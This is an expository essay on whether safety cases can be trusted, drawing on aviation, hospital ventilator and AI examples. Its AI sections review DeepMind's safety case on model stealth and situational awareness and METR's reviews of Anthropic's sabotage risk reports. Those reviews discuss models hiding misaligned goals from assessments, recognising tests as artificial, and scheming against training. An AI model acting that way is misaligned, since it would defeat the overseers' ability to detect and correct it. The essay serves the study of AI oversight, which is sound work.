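The reviewers then asked how strongly the tests supported the second branch. They followed the reasoning behind Kemeny and Oppenheim's measure but chose not to publish numbers, because the probabilities would have been subjective and the tests overlapped. Instead, they sorted the evidence into five categories, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. To do this, they considered whether the tests represented the ability in question, how clearly the model failed them, and whether the results would carry over to real use.

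| Claim about Gemini 2.5 Pro | Support from the tests |
|---|---|
| It does not reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks. | Moderate |
| It lacks top human-level stealth that would matter in use. | Weak |
| It does not reliably show the particular situational awareness that the tests measure. | Moderate |
| It lacks basic situational awareness that would matter in use. | Weak |

The weak ratings amount to an undercutting defeater, because the safety claim is about what the model could do outside the tests. DeepMind also had not shown that the model performed as well as it could on the tests. The two reviewers who did this exercise said it made them examine the evidence from several angles, but that its output was not directly useful.

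The team also wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments against a safety case. In one, it argued that the tests cannot justify a claim that dangerous abilities are absent. In another, it objected that DeepMind did not say what its human oversight consisted of, and that AI systems differ too much from employees for the comparison to apply. In the last, it argued that tests of a product are insufficient without evidence about how the organisation develops and manages it, as aviation and nuclear power require.

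DeepMind had listed some defeaters itself but expected its conclusion to hold in the near future. The reviewers assumed that DeepMind had accepted these defeaters as residual doubts, and objected that it had neither estimated the size of the doubts nor explained why they were acceptable.

None of this shows that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous. The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide whether to release the model or had written it only as research, and they judged it by the stricter standard for a release. DeepMind may also have had unpublished system models and hazard analyses. The reviewers praised the paper's clarity and openness and attributed its gaps to the state of the field.

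Some objections also depend on the reviewers' own method. Bloomfield helped to develop Assurance 2.0, and the team criticized DeepMind for departing from its associated notation, including by using "or" in the argument. The "or" is logically sound, and it means that only one of the two alternatives has to be true. But the undefined terms and the CrowdStrike example would trouble even a reader unfamiliar with Assurance 2.0.

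### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, has had much closer contact with the developer whose reports it reviews. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) concluded that the company's models posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of autonomous actions that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. It argued that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable at very complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning when it attempted them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one conversation to the next.

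For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read unredacted drafts, sent Anthropic written questions and interviewed key employees. It agreed with the report's conclusion and its claim about complex tasks, and "mostly" agreed with the other two claims. It objected that Anthropic had not said precisely which tasks counted as complex, and thought the company might be overconfident about how reliably it could monitor the model.

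The report changed during the review. An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and six significant issues, while the final version listed nine minor and three significant ones, some of them new. METR had also asked Anthropic to summarise some redacted information about how its models differed, and the published report gave more detail on this.

A second report, on Claude Opus 4.6, followed in February 2026. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) gives a separate verdict on each main claim.

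| Anthropic's claim about Claude Opus 4.6 | METR's verdict |
|---|---|
| The risk that its misaligned actions will substantially enable a catastrophe is very low but not negligible. | Agree |
| Anthropic's standard training is relatively unlikely to produce dangerous, coherent misaligned goals. | Agree |
| The company's assessment found no evidence of such goals. | Agree |
| The model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment. | Uncertain |
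| Limits on the model's abilities, together with existing safeguards, make ambitious harmful actions very difficult. | Agree |

The uncertain verdict affects the row above it. The assessment's failure to find dangerous goals is good evidence only if it would probably have found them had they existed. METR's doubt about this is an undercutting defeater. It noted that the model might have recognised the tests as artificial, and that other testing had revealed some less serious misbehaviour that the assessment had missed.

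METR's other major objection was that Anthropic had little evidence about the upper limit of the model's abilities. The main evidence was a small survey of Anthropic's own employees, which METR did not think would reliably detect worrying new abilities. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), about another Anthropic report, cited METR's earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. It added that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating all of it, a possibility Anthropic's argument had missed.

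Private correspondence resolved some of the objections to the report on Opus 4.6. Anthropic had scanned its training environments for features that might reward the model for seeking power. It told METR that the scan had failed on 4% of the environments, but that people had checked those and found nothing more worrying than in the rest. METR then downgraded the issue from significant to minor. Anthropic also disclosed that one experiment had methodological problems and the model had probably performed worse on it than reported. The lower score made the model look slightly less dangerous, but the disclosure made METR slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in the other experiments.

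METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines of a later draft. It admitted that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic did not have that evidence when it decided to release the model. A few weeks of use also provide only weak evidence about catastrophes that are rare or take months to develop.

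METR's verdicts probably differ from those on DeepMind's safety case partly because of METR's access to Anthropic. METR could ask Anthropic more than two dozen questions about Opus 4.6 and withdraw an objection when it received a good answer, while the reviewers of DeepMind's safety case had to count missing information as a gap. But the public cannot read the correspondence that satisfied METR, so they have to trust METR's judgment on those points.

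### Arguing from tests at release

Feakins and colleagues object to safety cases that focus on the finished model, and they compare AI models with aircraft engines to explain why. Engineers fire birds at an engine to see whether it survives, but they consider an aircraft safe because of decisions they made throughout its design, not just because it did not crash in tests. In an AI safety case, similar evidence might show how a developer chose training data to limit a model's knowledge of dangerous weapons, or why it rejected a design whose reasoning people would find hard to follow.

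Feakins and colleagues mainly criticise the research papers from which developers have taken the idea of a safety case. One influential framework, by Clymer and colleagues, deals specifically with decisions to deploy a model. In a later paper, Hilton and colleagues imply that arguments about an organisation's culture are relevant only to less capable systems. Feakins and colleagues think the opposite may be true, because people must rely more on the developers' judgement when a model is more capable and opaque.

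The researchers whom Feakins and colleagues criticise have considered development. Clymer and colleagues say that their framework could be adapted to decisions about whether to continue training. Hilton and colleagues discuss steps during development, and a paper by Buhl and colleagues draws on older industries' practice of maintaining a safety case throughout a system's life. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge all this but find it too brief.

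Developers also have a practical reason to rely on tests, since they often discover a large model's abilities only after training it. Tests of the model may then be more informative than evidence about training choices. This justifies thorough testing, but a safety case should still include the training choices that developers understand.

The criticism fits DeepMind's safety case well, since its evidence about the model came almost entirely from tests. It fits Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 less well, because one of that report's four main claims is about the company's training practices, and the scan of training environments was meant to find a cause of dangerous goals rather than their symptoms.

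The Nimrod case partly supports the critics. The safety case was written more than 30 years after the aircraft entered service, when changing the design would have been expensive, and its authors had strong reasons to confirm the existing belief that the aircraft was safe. But Haddon-Cave concluded that careful authors would still have found the fire hazard, and that the RAF would not have lost the aircraft. Starting late made the work harder, but carelessness caused most of the errors.

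### What a collection of cases leaves out

Accident inquiries examine safety cases only after something has gone wrong, so an aircraft that retires after 40 years without incident never has its safety case examined this way. Suppose that 1,000 safety cases are in use and that inquiries have shown five of them to be badly wrong. We cannot tell from those inquiries whether the other 995 all support true claims or whether hundreds of them cover dangerous systems that have not yet had an accident.

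Investigators also know the outcome. After the explosion, Haddon-Cave could concentrate on hazard H73, which had been one entry in a long list when BAE Systems was preparing the safety case. Missing fire equipment would have been a serious error even without the explosion, but hindsight can make other mistakes look more obvious than they were.

Regulators see safety cases for systems that have not failed, so they can better estimate how often the cases are wrong. *MASSC Issue 3* lists eight problems that Britain's Health and Safety Executive has found in poor examples, such as assertions in place of arguments and major hazards that nobody had identified. It does not give the share of safety cases with these problems.

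Outside reviews of AI safety cases avoid the bias towards accidents, but they are biased towards documents that developers choose to share. DeepMind published its argument and Anthropic gave METR access, so both documents may be better than those that no outsider has read. The reviews also assess how well the evidence supports a claim, not whether the claim is true. To estimate how often safety cases reach false conclusions, researchers would have to choose a sample without regard to outcome and follow each system. If the harm is rare, they might have to do this for longer than the system stays in use.

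## Studies of how people judge safety cases

Studying the people who write and review safety cases takes less time than following systems for decades. Reliabilists need such studies because they hold that a safety case justifies a belief only if the process of writing, reading and reviewing it mostly leads people to true conclusions. So far, researchers have mainly measured narrower things, such as whether a formula for confidence gives sensible answers or whether people judge the same argument the same way twice.

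### Formulas that calculate confidence

An assessor deciding whether to accept a safety case might prefer to calculate how much confidence it deserves. Typically, an analyst rates each piece of evidence, and a formula combines the ratings into a figure for the top claim. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a report for NASA by Graydon and Holloway (2016), examined twelve such techniques. The main evidence that proposers offered for a technique was usually an example with a plausible result.

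Graydon and Holloway first tried to reproduce each example to make sure they understood the technique. They then altered the example and checked whether the new result still made sense. Where they could, they kept the original weights and rules, so nobody could blame a strange result on their choice of numbers.

In a technique by Ayoub and colleagues, the analyst gives each piece of evidence three ratings, for sufficiency, insufficiency and uncertainty, which add up to 1. A claim is acceptable if its sufficiency is much higher than its uncertainty. Graydon and Holloway expanded the original example from two hazards to 21 and then tried several changes.

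| Version of the argument | Sufficient | Insufficient | Uncertain | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 hazards, with no failed evidence | 0.801 | 0.101 | 0.099 | Acceptable |
| The evidence about one hazard fails | 0.765 | 0.139 | 0.096 | Acceptable |
| All the original evidence holds, but the system has a bad operating record | 0.777 | 0.127 | 0.096 | Acceptable |
| The evidence about one hazard fails, and the analyst lists 19 of the other hazards as one | 0.079 | 0.053 | 0.868 | Unacceptable |

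In the second row, the evidence about one hazard rates only 0.05 for sufficiency and 0.90 for insufficiency. The overall result hardly changes, because good evidence about the other hazards masks the failure. But one uncontrolled hazard can destroy an aircraft, as H73 probably did with the Nimrod.

The last row describes the same system as the second, with the same failed evidence. The only difference is that the analyst has grouped 19 dangerous states under one heading instead of listing them separately. This grouping should make little difference to confidence in the system, but it reverses the verdict.

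Another technique gave 89.5% confidence that a system was safe when the analyst was 85% confident that the list of hazards was complete. When Graydon and Holloway cut confidence in the list to 0.1%, the result fell only to 86.4%. Under Rushby's rule for adding up doubts, an argument that depended on such a list would guarantee at most 0.1% confidence.

A third technique used four questions to assess a hazard log, including whether different people had written and checked it and whether there was information about their competence. Graydon and Holloway imagined two engineers with a long history of incompetence who work independently and have attended the right training. Their log could get the highest score because a record of incompetence counts as information about competence.

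Graydon and Holloway found counterexamples like these for nine of the twelve techniques. They could not test the other three, because two came without an example they could reproduce and the third had an example they could not usefully alter.

Graydon and Holloway accept that a technique that fails in contrived cases might still work well in most real ones, but they say that anyone who claims it does needs experiments or historical studies to show it. Their results give assessors a reason to investigate failed evidence rather than rely on a calculated figure alone.

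### How consistently people judge an argument

One of the twelve techniques had been studied in an experiment. Its inventors, Cyra and Górski, divided 31 master's students into three groups and gave each group a different kind of argument. The students rated their confidence in conclusions on a five-point scale, and later rated some of the same conclusions again, with the same information about the premises.

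A student's two ratings differed by 0.62 to 1.03 points, depending on the kind of argument (as a root mean square, which gives large differences extra weight). The students' ratings differed from the technique's by 0.66 to 1.10 points, so the technique's ratings were about as close to the students' as a student's two ratings were to each other.

That is encouraging for the technique, but Graydon and Holloway point out that Cyra and Górski used the same experiment to set its parameters and to test it. The students may also have judged the arguments wrongly, and a technique that agreed with them would then be wrong too. The students' inconsistency matters more for understanding reviewers. If professionals vary as much, a change of one point could turn a rejection into an acceptance with no change in the evidence. Professionals may well be more consistent, but the experiment did not include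 any.

The inventors of another technique asked 21 safety experts for their opinion of it after a presentation. Thirteen agreed that it would lead to more accurate assessments of evidence, and eight neither agreed nor disagreed. The experts had no record of the technique's results to judge it by, so their answers measure how appealing they found it.

### What practitioners rely on

In a 2024 study, researchers interviewed 19 practitioners about how they gain confidence in assurance cases, which include safety cases and similar arguments about security. The most common methods were review by colleagues, searching for defeaters, and comparison with checklists. The practitioners preferred qualitative methods and had concerns about numerical ones. They also described obstacles to using any method, including extra work, poor guidance, and doubts about whether to trust the results.

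The study included only 19 people, too few to establish how common each method is across industries. It also recorded what practitioners do and prefer but did not measure how often their judgements are right, so a popular review method could still miss most serious flaws.

Diemert and Weber (2025), in *Certus*, give some reasons why numerical methods remain rare in practice. A manager may not know whether 0.93 is enough confidence, or may misread it as a 7% chance that the system will fail. Few of the methods can account for defeaters. Diemert and Weber also report a lack of case studies and controlled experiments showing that the methods give trustworthy results, nine years after the NASA report asked for such studies.

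### Flaws in real safety cases

In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Holloway and Knight examined three industrial safety cases and found logical fallacies at a frequency they called significant. The fallacies followed common themes, so the researchers classified them to help safety case writers avoid them and regulators find them.

Three safety cases are too few to estimate how common fallacies are in general. The number of fallacies also does not show how many conclusions are false. An author can argue badly that a safe system is safe, and the simplified argument for the Boeing 737 MAX was valid but had a false premise. The study gives good reason to check the logic of safety cases, but it did not measure how well reviewers do this.

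Researchers could test reviewers by taking sound safety arguments, adding known flaws to some of them, and counting how many flaws each reviewer found and how often each objected to something correct. The second count is needed because a reviewer who rejected everything would never miss a flaw. Researchers could also measure how much reviewers agree. For example, the team that reviewed DeepMind's safety case found many gaps, but one cannot tell from a single review whether another team would have found the same ones.

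In *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues proposed using software to help detect fallacies, because manual reviews require a lot of labour and expensive expertise. Researchers could run the same experiment on a language model that reviews safety cases. A model that finds fallacies in the wording may still miss a factual error, such as the one about the Nimrod's hot duct.

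### Whether safety cases encourage confirmation bias

The best-known criticism of safety cases is Leveson's *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). According to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), one of its main charges is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion already reached. An engineer whose task is to argue that a system is safe may look harder for successful tests than for ways the system could kill someone. Haddon-Cave made a similar complaint about the people who wrote the Nimrod safety case.

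Leveson also wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had "much higher accident rates". *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* calls this a "bold statement" and says it drew much of the attention Leveson's paper received. A comparison between industries cannot show that safety cases cause accidents. Offshore drilling is dangerous however it is regulated, and governments may require safety cases in the industries where accidents are most likely. A better test would compare accident rates in the same industry before and after it adopted safety cases, while allowing for other changes in equipment and working practices.

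Supporters of safety cases take the charge of bias seriously. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some objections as based on false premises, such as the idea that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development, but they consider confirmation bias a credible risk. Hobbs (2015) goes further in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, saying that researchers have shown that producing a safety case without such bias is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible. Even if every author is biased, we would not know how often the bias leads to a false safety claim, because the evidence may be strong enough to support the claim anyway.

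A contributor to a safety engineers' mailing list disagreed in a 2014 message titled *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*. The writer had seen no systematic bias among assessors who worked with safety cases, and knew companies that presented the same arguments for the same equipment under both safety-case and civil aviation rules. This experience suggests that the format may change less than critics suppose. But it is weak evidence that bias is absent, because people often fail to notice a bias they share with their colleagues.

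Ayoub and colleagues hoped that their technique for calculating confidence would also reduce confirmation bias, because it makes reviewers consider how insufficient the evidence is as well as how sufficient. They reported that early experience was promising. But the altered example still passed under their technique after the evidence about one hazard had failed, so a method can make reviewers record unfavorable evidence without that evidence changing the result.

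### Risk reports as an alternative

Ryan Greenblatt makes a related objection to safety cases for advanced AI in Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*. He expects that asking researchers to argue that a model is safe would harm their thinking, especially at a company that would release the model even if they failed to show it was safe. Such a company would want the argument to make the company look as good as possible.

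Greenblatt would prefer companies to publish risk reports that collect the strongest evidence for and against danger, including incidents, broken commitments and the views of employees. Independent experts would review the reports and say whether the company had removed anything important before publication. The reports would not have to conclude how high the risk is.

Greenblatt also discusses the serious counterargument that the burden of proof should fall on the developer, who can avoid looking for evidence of danger. If evidence is scarce, a safety case may lead readers to conclude that the company cannot show its model is safe, which favours waiting. A risk report based on the same evidence may lead them to conclude that nobody has shown the model is dangerous, which favours release.

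Greenblatt agrees about the burden of proof but expects companies to respond with bad safety cases, and doubts that criticising them would be enough to stop a release. The proposal therefore allows a safety case inside the risk report, where outsiders can criticise it. This would keep much of the benefit of both documents, provided somebody has the power to act on the criticism.

One reader replied that a new name would do little to make company researchers discuss extreme dangers. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case already gathers evidence about risks throughout development, so Greenblatt's criticism applies mainly to the narrower version that AI researchers have adopted. Joshua Clymer, who helped introduce that version, reports that writing safety cases was useful because thinking about them drew attention to faults too rare to appear in tests but common enough to appear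 in use.

All sides of this exchange rely on argument or personal experience. Researchers could test the disagreement by giving two groups of engineers the same system with hidden hazards and asking one to write a safety case and the other a risk report. If the risk report group found many more of the hazards, that would be good evidence for Greenblatt's claim about the effect on authors. But the experiment would not reproduce the commercial pressure inside an AI company, which is a large part of the worry.

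### Independent checks in AI safety research

A safety case for an AI model often relies on published research, so errors in that research can carry over into the safety case. In July 2026, Navaie reported a pilot study of ten papers on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems' goals and behaviour acceptable to people. Navaie looked for five features in each paper.

| Feature | Papers with it | 95% interval for the wider literature |
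|---|---|---|
| Reports worst-case or adversarial results | 4 of 10 | 17% to 69% |
| Meets the standard for openness | 1 of 10 | 2% to 40% |
| Cites an independent check of its central claim | 0 of 10 | 0% to 28% |
| Discusses remaining risks or uncertainty | 9 of 10 | 60% to 98% |
| Meets the standard for complete reporting | 1 of 10 | 2% to 40% |

An independent check could be a replication, an outside audit or an attempt by outsiders to make the system fail. Navaie concludes that such checks cannot be common, but the interval includes rates above a quarter of papers, and Navaie classified the papers alone. A larger study is under way, with at least 30 papers and two people classifying them.

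The measure probably also misses some checks, because other researchers usually replicate a result after its publication, too late for the original paper to cite their work. The finding is therefore better evidence that authors publish before anyone outside has checked their claims than that nobody ever checks them. A developer who wants to use a new result in a safety case still has good reason to look for later replications.

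In a separate audit of eight papers, Navaie tried out a scoring system for research practices and reported an agreement score of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement. The audit found almost no structured records of uncertainty or numerical estimates of remaining risk, although nine of the ten papers in the pilot discussed their limitations in prose. Agreement on such scores shows that people can apply the system consistently, but not that papers with high scores are more often right.

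### Testing whether decision-makers understand

The person who approves a system is part of the process too. In August 2026, Barrett and colleagues reported a trial of their method for letting others assess that person's understanding. Besides the fictional robotics company, they applied it to the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, to see how it worked when the uncertainty and stakes were much higher.

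They were able to apply the method in both cases. Using it led them to change the robotics company's decision, the design of its system and the safety argument. This suggests that the method helps its users notice problems, at least when they include its inventors.

Nobody has yet taken the tests of understanding, so it is unknown whether people who score well would make better decisions. A useful trial would give the tests to people who then judge safety cases with known flaws. If high scorers accepted as many flawed cases as everyone else, the tests would be measuring something that does not help people judge safety cases.

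### How often accepted safety claims are false

None of these studies measured how often people accept a safety case for a system that is not acceptably safe. Even an excellent experiment that did so would not establish what share of accepted safety cases are for unsafe systems, because that also depends on how many of the systems reviewed are unsafe. Suppose, using invented figures, that reviewers reject 70% of safety cases for unsafe systems and accept 90% of those for safe ones. If half the systems reviewed were unsafe, 25% of the accepted cases would be for unsafe systems, compared with about 4% if one in ten were unsafe.

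| Unsafe systems among 100 submitted | Unsafe systems accepted | Safe systems accepted | Share of accepted claims that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 81 | about 4% |
| 40 | 12 | 54 | about 18% |

The reviewers are equally skilled in both rows, but their approval is much less reliable in the second. A record from an industry with mature designs may therefore be a poor guide to a new industry, even if the same people do the reviewing. The error rate depends on which group of safety cases someone counts, which is a practical form of the generality problem.

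Researchers could try to measure directly how often accepted safety cases have false claims. By the rule for failure-free trials, they would need a random sample of 59 accepted cases, all with true claims, to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 20 has a false claim. They would also have to check each claim independently. If every claim were that a system causes no more than one death in 10,000 recommendations, this would take about 30,000 recommendations without a death for each system, or nearly 1.8 million in total, and some doubt would remain about each claim.

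The error rate of safety cases is therefore unknown, for AI and for most other systems. It is above zero, since the Nimrod's safety case was wrong, and the fallacies found in three industrial safety cases suggest that weak arguments are not rare. Buhl and colleagues, who support safety cases for AI, acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence of how well they work, although most practitioners consider them effective. Habli and colleagues add that the same question is unanswered for most other safety activities, so a regulator who abandoned safety cases for this reason would have no obviously better-tested replacement. A hospital that accepts the ventilator system's safety case may be using a reliable process, but it has no measured error rate yet to show this.

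## Assurance methods that allow for error

A hospital that does not know how often accepted safety claims are false should plan for the possibility that its own claim is false. It can state the claim narrowly, list the remaining doubts, decide in advance what would make it withdraw the claim, and limit how many patients a mistake could affect before anyone notices. Engineers have methods for each of these steps, but few people have measured how well the methods work.

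### Narrowing the claim

So far, the hospital's claim has covered every patient in its adult intensive care unit. A more careful claim might cover only version 3.2 of the ventilator system, only until 30 June 2027, and only adults in the unit who do not have chronic lung disease. The claim would be that the system keeps the risks of early and late extubation within agreed limits for these patients, provided that a trained clinician tests the patient's breathing and makes the final decision.

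Each qualification addresses a weakness in the evidence. The version number limits the claim to the software that the testers examined, and the date requires the team to check again even if nothing seems wrong. Naming the unit matters because a model can perform worse in one place than its reported results suggest, as Epic's sepsis model did in Michigan, where it scored much lower than its maker had reported.

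Developers can also narrow a claim in response to evidence against it. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, give the example of a system that sometimes fails at low temperatures. Its developers can repair it or tell people not to use it below freezing, after which the failures no longer count against the claim. Goodenough (2015), in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, adds that they can dispute the evidence of failure or accept it and have less confidence in the claim.

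Jia and colleagues left out of their test the patients who needed the tube again within 48 hours. A claim that excluded these patients would be useless to the hospital, because nobody knows who they are when the model gives its advice. The hospital needs a new test for this problem.

### Ten doubts about the ventilator system

Suppose the team then collects every defeater it can think of, with help from night staff and an outside reviewer. The team can refute a defeater by showing that it is false, remove it by changing the system, the evidence or the claim, or knowingly accept it as a residual doubt. The results in this table are invented.

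| Possible defeater | Response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The test report describes another version. | The team compares the files, and they match. | Refuted |
| The program may show advice on the wrong patient's screen. | A proof rules this out. | Refuted |
| Readings reach the model hours late. | A month of records shows no delay over five minutes. | Refuted |
| The model is less accurate for local patients. | A test on local records gives similar accuracy. | Refuted |
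| The original test used readings from after the prediction. | The team repeats the test without them. | Removed |
| Night staff skip the breathing test. | The program hides its advice until a nurse records a successful test. | Removed |
| The model does worse for patients with lung disease. | The claim excludes them, and the program gives no advice about them. | Removed |
| The model does worse for patients who will need the tube again. | A new test has begun. | Open |
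| Clinicians gradually stop questioning the advice. | The hospital trains them and counts how often they overrule it. | Accepted |
| A rare illness appears in none of the records. | Staff report unusual patients to the team. | Accepted |

The team has refuted or removed seven of the ten. Two leading methods treat this result very differently.

### Eliminative argumentation and Assurance 2.0

Eliminative argumentation follows Francis Bacon's idea that people should gain confidence in a claim by ruling out reasons to doubt it. On this view, a successful test is valuable only if it eliminates a particular doubt. In *Eliminative Induction*, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein write the resulting confidence as a "Baconian probability", a term from the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen. If seven of ten identified doubts have been eliminated, they write 7|10 and read it as "seven out of ten".

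In their example, the claim is that the markings on a medical device's keypad are unambiguous. Experts reviewed the design and found no ambiguities, and the logs showed no user errors. This evidence raises further doubts, such as whether the experts reviewed the current design and whether the test users were typical. The evidence eliminates four of the six defeaters on the final list. The remaining two are that the users, or their working conditions, may have been unusual.

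People can always raise another doubt, and Goodenough and colleagues admit that this is disturbing at first. In practice, people stop when further doubts no longer seem credible. A reviewer of the ventilator system might point out that a nurse could record a breathing test that never took place. This credible doubt would replace the original one about night staff, and the count would fall to 6|10 until the team dealt with it.

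Assurance 2.0 has no such count. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, attaching even an uninvestigated doubt to part of a safety case makes that part "unsupported", along with every claim that depends on it. While the new test of the ventilator model is unfinished, the top claim is therefore unsupported, though not necessarily false, however well the team has dealt with the other nine doubts.

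The new test could confirm or refute the doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, say that a confirmed defeater requires a change to the argument, and possibly to the system, unless the people responsible judge the flaw insignificant and accept it as a residual doubt. Their method keeps refuted defeaters on file because later reviewers may have the same doubts.

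The stricter rule suits a decision about whether to switch the system on, because eliminative argumentation still leaves somebody to decide whether 7|10 is enough. But the rule is strict only if people use the word "insignificant" honestly. If the hospital called the open doubt insignificant to meet its launch date, the top claim would go from unsupported to supported without any new evidence. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* notes that Assurance 2.0 requires people to assess the risk from residual doubts but does not appear to provide a method.

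The methods are compatible in other respects. Assurance 2.0 lets authors argue by elimination, starting from the claim that the system is unsafe and refuting it. Goodenough and colleagues also care more about which doubts remain than about how many there are. They call every uneliminated defeater a residual doubt, whether or not anyone has accepted it, so readers comparing the methods have to check how each author uses the term.

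### Why seven out of ten is not 70%

Some defeaters are more likely or more serious than others, but a count gives them all equal weight. The three that remain for the ventilator system include the one most directly related to early extubation. If the team had resolved that one instead of the doubt about five-minute delays, the count would be the same but patients would be safer.

The count also depends on how people divide their doubts. The model uses 25 facts about each patient, and the team could have listed a separate doubt about late readings for each fact. The count would then rise from 7|10 to 31|34 with the same evidence.

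Goodenough and colleagues demonstrate this with a program made of four blocks of code. The claim is that no block has an error that makes it fail every time it runs. One successful test runs three of the blocks, so the count is 3|4. But the test follows one of only two routes through the program, so an argument based on routes gives 1|2. In both cases, the only remaining doubt is about the one untested block.

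In ordinary probability, if each block has a one in 1,000 chance of such an error, the probability that the program has none is 99.6% before the test and 99.9% afterwards. The count, by contrast, rises from 0|4 to 3|4. It shows how much of the program has been checked, whereas someone who saw only the two percentages might not realise that none of it had been checked before the test. But the count doesn't show how likely the claim is to be true.

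Assigning probabilities to individual defeaters is possible but unreliable. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* describes an experiment in which 50 copies of a language model estimated the chance that each of eight defeaters to a safety case about cyberattacks would hold. Seven of the estimates were between 62% and 73%, and the eighth, for a model that schemes to get around its training, was 19%. The copies agreed closely, but they could all have been wrong for the same reason.

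The paper leaves open whether eliminating a defeater should raise confidence or merely restore it. The answer probably depends on whether people had already allowed for the problem. If the hospital's team was 90% confident partly because it feared late readings, then finding no delays should make it more confident. If nobody had thought of late readings, learning that they were possible should first have lowered the team's confidence, and finding no delays then brings it back to about where it was.

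There is little evidence about how much either method improves safety. BlackBerry QNX, which sells an operating system for safety-critical equipment, used eliminative induction for a certification in 2018, after using other methods for the same product in six earlier years. The company thinks the method makes a safety case "more honest", but it is judging its own work. Better evidence would come from giving two teams the same flawed safety case and asking only one to list defeaters.

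### Conditions that end the claim's validity

A team that expects to be wrong sometimes should decide what evidence would reveal an error before it has a reason to ignore that evidence. The hospital could agree that its safety claim lapses if anyone changes the model, if the unit begins to admit a new kind of patient, or if staff have to put the breathing tube back too often. If the claim lapsed, the hospital would hide the system's advice until the team had reviewed the safety case. Suspending the system is easy at first because clinicians can wean patients without it, but will become harder if they lose practice.

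A numerical trigger can miss real problems and raise false alarms. Suppose staff normally have to reinsert the tube in 10% of patients, and the hospital suspends the system if this happens to nine or more patients in any group of 50.

| True rate of reinserting the tube | Chance that a group of 50 triggers a suspension |
|---|---|
| 10% (normal) | 6% |
| 20% (twice the normal rate) | 69% |

With these invented figures, a system that doubled the rate would still have about a 31% chance of going undetected in the first 50 patients. A lower trigger would detect such a system more often but would also suspend more systems that had not become worse.

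The team should also record why each doubt matters and when to revisit it, because the people who understood it may leave. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard form for this, which includes who raised the defeater, which version and setting it applies to, what risk remains after any remedy, and what would prompt a new assessment. The card for clinicians' growing trust in the system might call for a review if they overrule it half as often as in its first month.

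Gohar and colleagues derived 16 criteria for such records from 46 papers and their own experience. They tried the cards on two systems, which shows that people can fill them in. They have yet to carry out the wider trials and user studies needed to learn whether the cards help anyone find or fix more problems.

### Dynamic safety cases

In a dynamic safety case, people and software update the argument while the system is in use. Engineers in many industries already revise safety cases after a change, but a dynamic safety case links particular claims directly to measurements from the working system. For example, if the hospital's rate of reinserting tubes exceeded its limit, software could immediately mark the claim about clinicians' checks as unsupported.

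Diemert argues in *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases* that AI increases the need for assurance both before and during use. Assurance during use is particularly relevant to developers of frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose models, because they may discover a model's abilities only after release. Lee and colleagues build on an earlier proposal for a "dynamic safety-case management system" for such models and describe three linked tools. The first helps a developer assemble the safety case and add new results from tests and monitoring, the second helps a regulator or outside assessor check it, and the third stores the approved versions so that others can trace what changed.

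Software can update a number in a safety argument much more easily than it can detect that the argument is about the wrong thing. According to Gohar and colleagues, existing frameworks for continuous assurance need triggers specified in advance and do not handle changes of context. For example, if a nearby burns unit closed and its patients moved to the hospital, a nurse would notice on the first day, but every measurement might look normal for weeks while the model advised on patients unlike any in its records.

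Monitoring also provides only weak evidence about rare harm. A ventilator system with ten times the permitted risk of death would probably kill no one in its first year, so the hospital should watch for earlier signs, such as skipped breathing tests. Even these signs would not reveal patients who stayed on the ventilator too long.

The problem is worse when nobody knows what to look for. In the safety case about cyberattacks, the developer promises to detect new kinds of attack and take the model offline within seven days. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* points out that this reasoning is circular. The developer relies on monitoring because it cannot foresee the attacks. But people may doubt that monitoring would detect them in time, and to judge how serious that doubt is, they would have to estimate the harm from those same unforeseen attacks. The paper suggests relying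 more on resilience, so that hospitals, banks and others could withstand an attack that got through.

A hospital that learns of a fatal mistake cannot undo it but can protect later patients, whereas a developer whose model has helped to cause a catastrophe may have no second chance. For irreversible harms, a safety case therefore has to rest on evidence from before release and on limits to what the system can do.

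### Limiting exposure while knowledge is weak

A regulator can expand the use of a system as evidence about its safety accumulates. For example, the regulator might allow an AI to prescribe for acne without a doctor's visit, but only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician would approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review the AI's decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then check a weekly sample.

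If the doctor finds no errors in the first 100 cases, the rule for failure-free trials gives 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3%. After 500 cases without an error, the limit falls to about 0.6%. These figures hold only if the early patients resemble the later ones and the doctor would recognise an error. Even 500 cases would probably miss a rare harm, since a severe reaction that affects one patient in 10,000 has only about a 5% chance of appearing among them.

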